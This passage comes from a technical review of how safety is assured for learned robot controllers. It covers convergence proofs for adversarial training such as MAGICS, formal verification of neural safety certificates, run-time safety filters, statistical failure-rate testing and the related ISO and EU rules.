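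The implicit function theorem, which also gave the critic's correction, shows that every critic close to ω* has its own settled pair of actors, and that this pair changes smoothly with the critic. The settled actors are therefore a function of ω alone.

Because the critic learns slowly, it hardly changes over a short stretch of training, and the actors approach the settled pair for the current critic. Over a long stretch, the actors are almost always settled, so L depends only on ω. The critic's total derivative is the slope of this function, which curves upwards around ω*, so following the slope downhill leads to ω*.

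So far this describes smooth, noise-free motion, but real training takes separate steps with gradients estimated from samples. Wang and colleagues connect the two with a local Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling along the smooth motion and reaches its minimum at the point of rest. For a ball in a bowl with friction, energy is such a quantity. They use the function to show that the stepwise path and the smooth path draw together. Results from stochastic approximation, the theory of noisy step-by-step algorithms, show that shrinking steps eventually average the noise away. Wang and colleagues take this last part of the argument from earlier work on Stackelberg learning.

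The printed proof assumes that J curves downwards in every direction the controller can move while the disturbance stays fixed. Nash equilibria meet that condition, but some minimax equilibria don't, including the one in the earlier two-weight example. The proof as printed therefore covers only Nash equilibria, but its later steps don't seem to need the assumption, so it can probably be repaired.

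The words "almost surely" are also too strong as they stand. Errors that average to zero can still be large, and one large error early in training can push the weights out of the neighbourhood. Without an extra condition to prevent this, the result holds only for runs that stay near the equilibrium.

### What follows from the theorem alone

For a run that meets the conditions and stays in the neighbourhood, four things follow:

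- The weights approach one fixed setting, so two sufficiently late stopping times give almost the same controller.
- All three gradients shrink to zero, which an engineer can monitor during training.
- In the limit, the controller and the disturbance are at a strict local minimax equilibrium of J.
- In the limit, no small change to the critic's weights reduces its average error once the actors have responded.

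The last two depend on averages over sampled states, and J depends on the critic's estimates. None of the four includes an individual state of the robot.

MAGICS also has a companion result, Proposition 1, that may be more useful in practice. It extends Fiez and Ratliff's result to three networks and shows that a large enough τ makes every false equilibrium unstable, apart from degenerate cases.

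An engineer can see whether a run has settled but usually can't tell whether it started in the right neighbourhood. If the run has settled and τ is high enough, Proposition 1 is a reason to think it settled at a genuine equilibrium. But the engineer has no practical way to confirm that τ was high enough.

### Similar theorems without an adversary

Researchers had already proved convergence for other kinds of safe reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, MAGICS is the first method of its kind with a proof for several competing networks. The earlier methods train a single policy to collect reward while obeying a safety constraint. The policy maximises its reward minus a penalty, which is the size of the violation multiplied by a weight called a Lagrange multiplier. The weight rises for as long as the violations continue.

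*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) applies this to a limit on average cost. Its proof uses three learning speeds, for the critic, the policy and the Lagrange multiplier. To show that training ends at a policy within the limit, the paper assumes that every local minimum satisfies the constraint. The safety conclusion therefore depends heavily on this assumption, as well as on convergence.

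A controller can meet a limit on average violations and still crash. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (RCRL), therefore constrain the worst violation over the whole future. This resembles the safety value, but with no disturbance and the sign reversed. RCRL gives each state its own penalty weight. The weight would grow without limit in states where failure is unavoidable, so they cap it. They prove that the policy converges almost surely to a locally optimal one, provided that the number of states and actions is finite, some policy of the chosen form satisfies the constraints, the functions are smooth, and the learning rates are ordered as the proof requires.

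In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) extend the idea to environments with randomness, where even the best policy may have some chance of failing. Their method, RESPO, adds a network that estimates the probability of ever violating the constraint. They prove a theorem of the same form with four learning speeds.

| Method | Learning order, fastest to slowest | Condition on starting weights | States and actions |
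|---|---|---|---|
| RCRL | Critics, policy, price | None stated | Finite |
| RESPO | Critics, policy, violation estimate, price | None stated | Finite |
| MAGICS | Disturbance, controller, critic | Near the equilibrium | Continuous |

The RCRL and RESPO theorems show that training converges to a locally optimal policy, which may be worse than some distant alternative. Unlike the MAGICS theorem, they don't require training to start near the policy it converges to. But they assume finitely many states and actions, which a robot with continuous joint angles doesn't have. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions may be "strict and ideal" and that they had to simplify the algorithm for larger problems.

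MAGICS also reverses the critic's place in the order. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a fast critic converges to the value of the current policy, so every policy update uses an up-to-date evaluation. In MAGICS, the critic is updated slowly, and the actors converge against a critic that may still be wrong. MAGICS therefore needs the computationally demanding correction for the actors' response.

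Unlike MAGICS, RCRL has a result about which states stay safe. Yu and colleagues prove that if the starting states include every state that some policy could keep safe, then any policy that satisfies all the constraints keeps all those states safe. This follows almost directly from the definition of the constraints, and the convergence proof matters only if the policy that training converges to satisfies them. On a double integrator, a point that moves along a line with limited acceleration, the learned safe set closely matched the numerical solution. This is good evidence for a system with two state variables, but a grid method could already solve a problem that small.

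Ganai and colleagues also tested whether the learning order matters in practice by making the violation estimate learn faster or slower than their theory prescribes. Both changes reduced the reward. When the estimate learned too fast, it tracked the current policy's chance of failure instead of the safest policy's. When it learned too slowly, the penalty on violations could grow so large that the policy gave up reward to avoid them. These results support taking the conditions of convergence proofs seriously when choosing learning rates. However, the harm was to performance, because the policies became too cautious.

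By 2026, other papers were relying on the MAGICS theorem. Both Oh et al. and *Turning Safety into Competence* cite it as showing convergence to a local minimax solution, and neither adds a new proof that training converges. Both leave out the condition that training must start near the equilibrium, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the theorem covers every run that starts from random weights.

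## The view that the finished controller must be proved safe or checked as it runs

A trained controller is a fixed list of numbers, so an engineer can examine it without knowing how it was trained. On this view, only that examination matters for safety. A controller that passes is safe even if its training never converged, and a theorem about training cannot make up for a failure. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, describe their proof method as "agnostic to the neural network training". Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2023), in *ISAACS*, treat their trained controller as an "untrusted oracle" whose plans must pass a check before the robot uses them.

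One reason for this view is that training reduces a value network's average error over sampled states, while a single bad state can invalidate a safe set. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) write in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that "not a single counterexample is allowed". Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) compare robots with lifts in *Gameplay Filters*. Engineers certify a lift for every load up to its limit, not for 95% of them, and Nguyen and colleagues think robots that could hurt people should likewise be safe under every push up to a limit.

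### What has to be proved

A formal proof concerns a certificate, a function W that marks out a set of states, namely those where W(x) is zero or more. The set is safe if two conditions hold for every state in it:

- The margin g(x) is zero or more.
- Some control u gives W(f(x, u, d)) ≥ 0 for every disturbance d within the bound.

Together they mean that the set contains no failures and that the robot can always stay inside it, whatever the disturbance. W doesn't have to equal the true safety value V. Any valid certificate marks out part of the robust safe set, and a cautious one marks out a smaller part.

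For the cart that has to stop before a wall, W = p − v²/4 is a valid certificate. It is more cautious than the true value, p − v²/6, requiring 2.25 m of room at 3 m/s instead of 1.5 m. W = p − v²/8 is not valid, and one counterexample is enough to reject it. At 3 m/s and 1.125 m from the wall, W equals zero, so this state belongs to the set. After a tenth of a second of full brakes and full push, the cart is 0.84 m from the wall at 2.7 m/s, and W has fallen to −0.07.

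But p − v²/8 would pass if the engineer left the push out of the condition, because it is the exact safety value for a cart that nothing pushes. Anyone told that a certificate has been "verified" therefore needs to know which disturbances the condition included.

### Bounds over boxes of states

Verification software calculates a lower bound on the network's output over a whole box of states at once, because infinitely many states can't be tested one by one.

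A network with one input shows how this works. Let r(z) be the ReLU function, a standard building block of neural networks, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. The network is

N(x) = 0.4 + r(x) − r(2x − 1)

and the task is to prove that N(x) is never negative for x between 0 and 1. Over the whole range, r(x) is at least 0 and r(2x − 1) is at most 1, so N is at least −0.6. That bound is correct but too loose to be useful, because it combines the lowest value of r(x), at x = 0, with the highest value of r(2x − 1), at x = 1. Splitting the range tightens it.

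| Range of x | r(x) is at least | r(2x − 1) is at most | N is at least | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.6 | Split |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | Proved |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.1 | Split |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Proved |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.15 | Proved |

The three proved ranges cover every x from 0 to 1, so the proof is complete.

A box can fail because its bound is too loose, as happened twice here, and then the software splits it and tries again. It can also fail because the condition is false somewhere inside, so the software looks for a state that breaks the condition. If it finds one, the certificate is invalid and more splitting won't help. The usual remedy is to add the counterexample to the training data, retrain the network and start the proof again.

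Vertovec and colleagues tighten the bounds by letting them vary linearly with the state instead of staying constant across a region. They work in continuous time, where the second condition depends on how fast W changes as the robot moves, so they also bound the network's gradient and the equations of motion. Their regions are triangles, or the equivalent shapes in higher dimensions, which they split along the longest edge. They do most of the splitting where W or the condition is close to zero.

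They proved all six of their benchmark certificates on a desktop computer with an old graphics card. The easiest took 1.7 seconds and 1,432 regions, and the hardest took 36 minutes and just over 3 million regions. An older solver that works with the exact formulas needed more than ten minutes for the easiest and timed out on two others. The proofs show that a suitable control exists at every state in the set, but only for a model written as equations and without disturbance.

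### A certificate for a small racing car

In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) trained a neural certificate, formally verified it, and used it on a physical one-tenth-scale racing car.

The proof covers a simpler version of the second condition, which leaves out the disturbance. The condition is that one fixed backup policy, a standard linear controller with limited output, keeps the robot in the set. A neural network represents the robot's motion under that policy, so the entire question is about ReLU networks.

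Each ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once the on-off pattern across all the units is fixed, the network is linear and easy to analyse. The solver searches through the patterns, ruling out large groups at a time, until it finds a state that breaks a condition or proves that none exists. The certificates are small, with two layers of 32 units.

Each failed proof attempt returns only one counterexample, so finding every fault this way would be slow. Yang and colleagues therefore used a faster search, which follows gradients towards states that break a condition, and called the solver only when the search found nothing. Clement and colleagues point out that this search explores small neighbourhoods and can miss violations elsewhere. Their method samples states from the whole space, labels those that break a condition, and trains randomised decision trees to draw boxes around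 them. The certificate is then retrained on many counterexamples from each box. The solver is still needed for the proof, because the boxes only guide the training.

The comparison of the two methods covered five systems, with three random starts for each. The certified share in the table is the percentage of states that lie inside the proved set, counting only states that the backup policy can keep safe for 100 steps.

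| System | State variables | Certified share, older method | Certified share, new method | Minutes, older method | Minutes, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 4 | 2 |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 97 | 21 |
| Racing car | 4 | None | 61.6% | Over 150 | 29 |
| Cart with pole | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 139 | 33 |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 133 | 29 |

The older method never produced a certificate for the racing car within the time limit. On the cart with a pole, the new method was faster but certified slightly less. Clement and colleagues attribute the shortfall to boxes fitting a curved boundary badly. The speed-ups are rough estimates, because the older method's times on the unicycle and the robot arm varied greatly between the three starts.

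The final proof took less than 80 seconds on average for every system. Most of the remaining time went into producing a network that could pass it.

Clement and colleagues then use the certificate as the monitor in the simplest kind of filter, with the backup policy as the fallback. They prove that a robot that starts in the set never leaves it, because the filter checks the task policy's actions as the robot runs and the solver has already checked the backup policy's actions.

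This theorem assumes that the learned model matches the robot's dynamics exactly throughout the set. This can't be true for the pendulum, because its equations of motion contain a sine and a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Clement and colleagues suggest adding a margin to the condition to account for the error, but the conditions they verify don't include one.

For the racing car, the four state variables are its distance from the planned path, its heading error, and the free space on its left and right. The verified model leaves out speed and treats the free space as constant. In a more realistic simulator, with a steering delay and sensing errors, the car collided in all five test runs under the task controller alone and in four under the backup policy alone. With the filter, it had no collisions, though the filter overrode the task controller about 58% of the time. The physical car then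 used the same certificate and drove around six obstacles on a track that was new to it.

The theorem explains only part of this success. The simulated runs included disturbances that the verified model leaves out, and the car braked whenever its predicted state fell outside the certified set, where the theorem does not apply.

### The largest systems

With six state variables, the robot arm seems close to the largest system for which a neural certificate can be proved to ensure safety forever. Yang and colleagues explain that the computation needed for verification typically grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In their experiments, verifying a fairly small network for a system with four variables could take more than two hours.

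Researchers have handled larger systems by proving a weaker guarantee. They start from one box of states and bound where the controller can take the robot over a limited time, rather than looking for a set that the robot never leaves. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) does this for a linear model of a quadrotor with six state variables, and reduces the number of splits by also bounding the curvature of the network. *Closing the Loop* (2026) includes a quadrotor with twelve state variables. Its starting box allows positions and velocities to vary by up to 0.4 either way, but the drone's tilt and rotation rates start at exactly zero. In this benchmark, the drone must reach a target altitude and has no unsafe region to avoid.

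Proofs of permanent safety have therefore covered systems of about the same size as grids can handle, and grids reach their limit at five or six state variables. Grid solutions can also include a worst-case disturbance, which the proofs by Vertovec and colleagues and by Clement and colleagues do not. In their tutorial, Wang and colleagues checked the learned certificates for a racing car with seven state variables by sampling instead of formal proof. The quadruped that MAGICS controls has 36 state variables.

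### Rolling out an untrusted controller

An alternative is to check only what the robot is about to do. ISAACS, the training method that preceded MAGICS, comes with a check of this kind. At each control cycle, the filter goes through four steps:

1. It simulates the task policy's proposed action for one step and then the trained safety controller for a fixed number of steps, H, with no disturbance. The result is a reference path.
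2. It calculates a simple feedback rule that steers the robot back towards this path after a push.
3. It calculates a forward-reachable set for each step, a region that contains every state the robot could be in by then under any disturbance within the bound.
4. It enlarges these regions by the size of the robot and checks that none of them touches a failure, and that the feedback rule never asks for more than the motors can deliver.

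If the plan passes, the robot takes the proposed action. If it fails, the robot follows the last plan that passed.

The cart example shows why the reachable sets matter. The cart has been coasting while the disturbance pushes it at full strength, and it is now 1.695 m from the wall, moving at 3.1 m/s. The task policy's next action is to coast for another tenth of a second. With no further push, the cart could coast that long, then brake fully and stop about 18 cm short of the wall. But the disturbance can be anything up to a full push, and under a full push the cart would need about 33 cm more room than it has. The forward-reachable sets therefore extend past the wall, and the filter rejects the action even though the reference path looks safe.

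Hsu and colleagues trained an adversary along with the controller but deliberately left the adversary out of this check, because a poor one would miss the most dangerous pushes and the filter would approve actions it should reject. A poor controller makes the filter overcautious instead, because its plans fail.

If the safety controller's plan from the starting state passes the check, their theorem guarantees that the filter keeps the robot out of failure for H + 1 steps under every disturbance within the bound. Each later plan that passes renews the guarantee. To make it permanent, the plans must also end in a set of states where a known controller can keep the robot indefinitely. For the cart, this set could be the states where it stands still in front of the wall.

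Hsu and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated car with only five state variables, so they could compute the true worst disturbance on a grid. They used 395 starting states from which the safety controller could survive but the task policy would fail. With a lookahead of 50 steps, or five seconds, the filter kept the car safe every time. The success rate was 99% when the filter instead simulated the controller against the learned adversary, and 94% when it relied on the sign of the critic's estimate. Raising the critic's threshold slightly increased that 94% to 100%, but with no guarantee, and engineers would find it hard to choose the right threshold before deployment.

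The theorem applies to a model with known equations of motion, and it needs a true bound on the error from treating those equations as linear near the reference path. The experiment replaced this bound with a 5% increase in the assumed disturbance, so the safety guarantee for the tested version depends on whether that increase is large enough to cover the error.

### Playing out the game before acting

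Reachable sets tend to include many states that the robot would never reach, which makes the filter intervene too often. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the ISAACS filter overrode the task policy about five times as often as a filter with the exact safety value. Their gameplay filter replaces the sets with one simulated match, which is fast enough to run on the full 36-variable model of a quadruped.

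In the match, the robot takes the task policy's action for one step and then follows the learned fallback policy, while the learned adversary pushes it throughout. The robot wins if it reaches a stable stance within the time limit without failing. If it wins, the filter lets the task policy continue; otherwise, the fallback policy takes over.

Requiring a stable stance matters because a robot that is still upright at the end of a match may be about to fall. In simulation, the filter kept every run safe even when matches lasted only ten steps, although shorter matches made it intervene more often. A version that only required the robot not to fall during a short match led to more failures than having no filter. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) found a related problem when a quadruped had to jump a 25 cm gap. A filter designed only to get the robot across often did so, but left it likely to fall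 while landing. A filter that also required the robot to remain safe afterwards had a much higher success rate over 1,000 simulated episodes per filter.

Nguyen and colleagues trained their networks in simulation with forces of up to 50 newtons on the torso and counted it as a failure if anything other than a foot touched the ground. They then tugged on a real quadruped, the Ghost Robotics Spirit S40, as it walked, and sent it over rough ground that the simulator did not include.

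| Controller | Tugging: runs without a fall | Tugs withstood | Rough ground: runs without a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy with gameplay filter | 7 of 10 | 53 of 56 | 10 of 10 |
| Task policy with critic-based filter | 4 of 10 | 22 of 28 | 5 of 10 |
| Task policy alone | 0 of 10 | 6 of 16 | 5 of 10 |

With the gameplay filter, the weakest tug that made the robot fall peaked at 52.7 newtons, slightly outside the bound. With the critic-based filter, a tug of 40 newtons was enough to make it fall. The extra safety made the robot slower on rough ground, where successful runs took 41 seconds on average with the gameplay filter and 16 seconds without any filter.

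On a second robot, the Unitree Go2, the gameplay filter prevented a fall in 8 of 10 runs, including all five in which the tugs stayed within 50 newtons. It failed only at forces above 104 newtons. But the robot's built-in walking controller did almost as well, preventing a fall in 7 of 10 runs, including every run in which the tugs stayed within 50 newtons. Nguyen and colleagues warn that nobody can repeat a tug exactly, so these comparisons are approximate.

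A win shows only that the robot can survive one sequence of pushes in the simulator. If the adversary always found the worst pushes, a robot that beat it could withstand any disturbance within the bound. Nguyen and colleagues can't show that the adversary finds the worst pushes, because they have no guarantee that training converged. They therefore warn against relying on the filter alone where failure would be unacceptable.

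Their own stress test supports the warning. They trained a new adversary to defeat the finished filter, and the simulated robot stayed safe in only 3% of 1,000 games. Under random pushes from the same starting states, it stayed safe in 84%. Some of these states may have been ones where no controller could have kept the robot safe, so the 3% probably exaggerates the filter's weakness, but the random pushes clearly missed many failures.

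### The reply that checks depend on training

The gameplay filter checks safety at run time, but it needs a well-trained adversary to keep the robot safe. Convergence theorems are meant to address this kind of problem. The MAGICS-trained filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* is also a run-time check, and it depends on training in a similar way.

Supporters of convergence can also argue more broadly that even a formal proof can only certify safety that training has achieved. Suppose the cart's backup policy brakes at 2 m/s² instead of 4. Against the full push, the cart slows at only 1 m/s², so at 3 m/s it needs 4.5 m to stop, three times as far as with the best controller. A verifier could correctly certify a safe set for this policy, but a filter using it would intervene far too early. If the policy braked at only 1 m/s², the certified set would contain no state in which the cart was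 moving towards the wall.

Yang and colleagues found that retraining a certificate on counterexamples tends to shrink its safe set, because the easiest way to fix a bad state is to remove it from the set. In some of their experiments, the set became empty. An empty set meets both conditions of the proof, since it contains no states that could violate them, but it is useless to a robot. To counter this, Yang and colleagues add a training term that rewards the network for including states from which the robot enters the safe set in one step.

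The results of Clement and colleagues also support the reply. When they replaced their boxes with counterexamples sampled at random, the robot arm still had no certificate after 5,000 rounds of training. With the boxes, it had one after about 2,100 rounds. Both runs used the same conditions and solver, so the choice of training data determined whether the arm got a certificate. Their certified shares also count only states that the backup policy can keep safe, so even a share of 100% would leave out any state that only a better policy could keep safe.

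Better training can also improve the controller. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on a quadruped, MAGICS produced more robust controllers than the previous best method, in simulation and on the physical robot.

Someone who insists on proof can accept all of this. When the check is sound and the robot starts inside the certified set, bad training makes the robot overly cautious but not dangerous. Good training also doesn't require a convergence theorem. Clement and colleagues obtained their certificates without one, and a run that provably converges could still end at a controller with a small certified set. The reply is stronger for large robots, because none of these formal proofs comes close to covering a quadruped with 36 state variables, and the check that does run on one relies on an adversary that has to be trained.

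## The view that safety must be measured

On this view, a safety statement should give a failure rate in stated operating conditions, with enough trials to support it. For a delivery robot it might read "fewer than one fall in 10,000 trips, indoors, with loads up to 10 kg, at 95% confidence". Anyone with the robot and enough time can count how often it falls, even if it is too complex for formal proof. The result does not depend on how engineers trained the controller or whether training converged. Physical trials also test the real motors, sensors and floor, so nobody has to assume that a model of them is accurate.

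It matters whether a robot's error rate is given per movement or per day. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time would make 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a robot fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, a clean record rules out any p that would have produced it less than 5% of the time. The largest p that survives satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is

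p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| About 3 million | One in a million |

For large n the limit is close to 3/n, so each tenfold improvement in the claim needs ten times as many trials.

Several results that look perfect are weaker by this standard. The gameplay filter of Nguyen and colleagues got a real quadruped across rough ground in all ten runs, but its true failure rate could still be one in four. Oh and colleagues' filter kept a simulated quadruped safe in all 50 runs, and its true failure rate could still be almost 6%.

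When there are failures, the upper limit is the failure probability p at which the chance of seeing that many failures or fewer is 5%. Two failures in 50 trials give an observed rate of 4% and an upper limit of about 12%.

For a machine that runs continuously, a rate per hour makes more sense. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT), and setting this to 0.05 gives λ = 3.0/T. Showing fewer than one failure in a million hours therefore takes about three million hours without a failure, or 342 years for a single robot. A thousand robots running around the clock would need about four months. One failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

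All of this assumes independent trials. Ten runs by one robot in one afternoon share a battery, a calibration and a patch of carpet, so they provide less evidence than the formula suggests.

### Millions of trials in simulation

Most laboratories can't run three million physical trials, but a simulator easily can. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) used simulation to check safe sets that a neural network had learned. In their main example, three cars each move at constant speed and can only steer, and a failure occurs when any two come too close. The system has nine state variables, which is too many to compute the safe set on a grid.

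They draw starting states at random from the set that the network labels safe, simulate the learned controller from each one, and count the failures. A result from scenario optimisation, a theory of decisions based on random samples, turns the count into a bound. If k of N samples fail, they choose ε so that

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β

Then, with confidence 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of the set is unsafe. With k = 0 and β = 0.05, this is the zero-failure bound again.

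In one run, 731 of 3,684,118 sampled states led to a failure, about one in 5,000. At 90% confidence, at least 99.979% of the set was safe. An earlier method by the same researchers accepted no failures, so a few bad states could force it to discard a large region. Tolerating some failures enlarged the safe set from a volume of 0.56 to 0.81 but lowered the certified share of safe states from 99.999% to 99.974%. Whether the larger set is worth the added risk depends on how much harm a collision would do. A formal verifier would reject the larger set as soon as it found one counterexample.

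Sampling can also improve the critic. Lin and Bansal retrained their value network on the simulated outcomes without changing the controller. For a rocket that had to land while avoiding no-go zones, they could not certify any set of states at 99.99% with the original network. After retraining, they could certify a set with a volume of 0.19. The controller could already land safely from those states, but the original network had not identified them reliably.

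The car and rocket simulations included no disturbances. Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work, so their bounds don't yet cover the game that MAGICS is meant to solve.

### Calibrating a critic

Conformal prediction uses the same kind of sampling to attach an error allowance to a predictor. Suppose an engineer takes the cart that has to stop before a wall and tests its critic in 19 randomly chosen states. In each state, the engineer simulates the fallback policy and records how much the critic overestimated the smallest margin, and the largest overestimate is 10 cm. If a twentieth state is drawn the same way, its overestimate is equally likely to rank anywhere among the twenty, so the chance that it exceeds all the others is at most 1 in 20. Subtracting 10 cm from every estimate therefore gives a value that is too high at most 5% of the time.

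With the exact value, the cart's filter allowed a tenth of a second of coasting because the next state had a value of about 0.09 m. If this critic had given that value, the deduction would lower it to −0.01 m and the filter would brake at once.

The 5% is an average over all the samples the engineer might have drawn. An unlucky set of 19 could contain only easy states. At 95% confidence, the critic's corrected estimate is too high at most 14.6% of the time, the same as the zero-failure bound for 19 trials. Lin and Bansal prove that this connection is general by showing that split conformal prediction, the standard version, reduces to scenario optimisation.

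### Five filters on a highway

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, applied conformal prediction to complete safety filters. In their simulation, a car has to overtake the vehicle in front while another approaches from the opposite direction. The system has ten state variables. A violation means hitting a vehicle or leaving the road. The task policy drives forward without trying to avoid the other vehicles.

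They trained five critics, each with its own fallback policy, from different random starting weights. They then worked in two stages:

1. They calibrated each critic on 10,000 states, with only one state from each simulated drive because neighbouring states in a drive are too alike. The deduction was large enough to cover the critic's overestimate in 94% of cases. The filter switches to the fallback policy when the critic's estimate for the next state, minus the deduction, is zero or less.
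2. They ran the finished filter from new random starts and counted the drives with a violation, which gives a bound of the same form as Lin and Bansal's.

An ensemble of the five takes over only when all five corrected estimates indicate danger. It then follows the fallback policy with the highest corrected value. The table gives results over 50 drives.

| Filter | Deduction | Drives with a violation |
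|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46% |
| Network 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| Network 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| Network 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| Network 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Network 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| Ensemble, choosing again at every step | – | 4% |
| Ensemble, keeping its choice until the danger passes | – | 6% |

The filters with bigger deductions had more violations, even though a bigger deduction makes a filter more cautious. Tabbara and colleagues think network 2's filter intervened so early that its fallback policy had to drive from states that were rare in its training. The deduction can correct when the filter switches to the fallback policy, but it can't improve the policy itself.

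Tabbara and colleagues write that the ensemble matched the best single network. In their table, the violation rate is 4% for the ensemble and 2% for the best network. That is a difference of two violations against one, and 50 drives are too few to tell the rates apart. The upper limits on the two rates are about 12% and 9%. The ensemble's clearer benefit is that including network 2 did little harm.

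The second stage matters because the assumption behind the first may fail, as Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge. They collected the calibration states with a filter that made no deduction. With the deduction, the car switches earlier and visits different states. Testing the finished filter avoids this problem, as long as the test drives resemble the real ones.

### When deployment differs from the test

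Every bound in this section requires test cases and deployment cases to come from the same source. The exact condition, called exchangeability, is that shuffling the test cases together with the next deployment case does not change their joint probability.

Suppose a cart always stops in time on level floors but hits the wall in half its runs on steep ramps. If ramps make up 1% of the test runs, its failure rate is 0.5%, and it has a 61% chance of completing 100 tests without a failure. That failure rate is correct for the test conditions, but at a site where ramps make up 40% of runs, the same cart fails 20% of the time.

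An adversary causes more failures than random pushes because it can search for the rare bad cases. The one that Nguyen and colleagues trained against their finished gameplay filter made the simulated quadruped fail far more often. Even hardware trials in which a person tries to topple the robot test only the attacks that person thinks of. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) discusses a related gap, which is that a set can contain almost all of the probability without accurately outlining where the system can go. Closing this gap requires further conditions on the set's geometry, the dynamics and the density of the samples.

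One response is to keep calibrating while the robot runs. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes a filter that compares each prediction with the critic's assessment one step later. If the predictions have been too optimistic too often, the filter raises its threshold for letting the task policy act.

A critic was trained for a simulated car at constant speed, then tested with the speed, the steering or both varied at random. With a fixed threshold, violations rose from 1.2 steps per run to between 3.4 and 4.8, in runs of about 600 steps. With the adaptive threshold, they rose from none to between 1.7 and 2.4. In a harder task with obstacles, violations averaged 287 per 1,000 steps with no filter, 140 with the fixed threshold and between 20 and 54 with the adaptive one. With either filter, the car reached about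 one goal per run instead of six.

A violation here means that the critic's estimate fell below a threshold, not that a collision occurred. If the critic is wrong about a state, the count is wrong too. The guarantee is also weaker. It holds when conditions change, but it limits only the long-run share of steps on which the prediction was too optimistic, and the car experiment set that limit at 20%. Huriot and colleagues call this a "soft safety guarantee". Because a walking robot can fall after one bad step, such a guarantee would offer limited assurance of its safety.

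### What the rules require

Machine safety already uses failure rates. ISO 13849, the international standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, sorts safety functions into five performance levels by how often they may fail dangerously. The last column below applies the zero-failure bound to each level.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Failure-free hours needed to show it by testing |
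|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| b | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| c | 3 in a million | 1 million |
| d | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| e | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

Manufacturers calculate the failure rate for level d from the reliability of the components, the amount of redundancy and the share of faults that the system detects, rather than by running a robot for 342 years. For software, the standard relies mainly on requirements for how engineers develop and check it. If a neural network chooses the wrong step while its hardware is working correctly, that error adds nothing to the calculated rate. Level d for the electronics therefore doesn't mean one fall per million hours, and a proof about training can't be used in the calculation.

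In 2025, ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218, its standard for industrial robots. They don't address the risks of a robot that moves around, according to the ISO proposal for a separate standard on self-balancing machines. ISO lists that standard, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft under consultation. It will cover legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay upright, in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. Cutting the power is the usual emergency measure, but it can create a hazard with these robots because they may fall. Service robots in homes and shops come under ISO 13482, and ISO lists a revised edition as a final draft in the approval phase. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that standards lag behind the technology.

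ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is binding and applies from 20 January 2027. Some of its requirements resemble a worst-case guarantee more than a failure rate. For example, self-propelled machines must be able to slow down and stop safely under all the loads, speeds, ground conditions and gradients that the manufacturer allows for. Autonomous mobile machines must, where relevant, have a remote supervision function and must not operate while it is inactive.

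Some learned safety systems will need an outside assessor. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories of product that need one, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. It isn't obvious from the wording whether this covers a network that engineers train once and then freeze.

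The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) instructs the European Commission to add more detailed requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Under the regulation, an AI system has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, a definition that fits a safety filter well. But the system counts as high-risk only if the machine also belongs to a category that requires outside assessment. The British government expects few machines to qualify at present, according to *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy.

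The same document lists what the new requirements must reflect: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, human oversight, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. A proof that training converges isn't on the list. A manufacturer could presumably include one in the technical documentation, but it wouldn't replace testing. The EU's AI Act, the source of these duties, requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". That is close to the view that safety must be measured, although the Act lets the manufacturer choose the thresholds.

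### Rare failures and software updates

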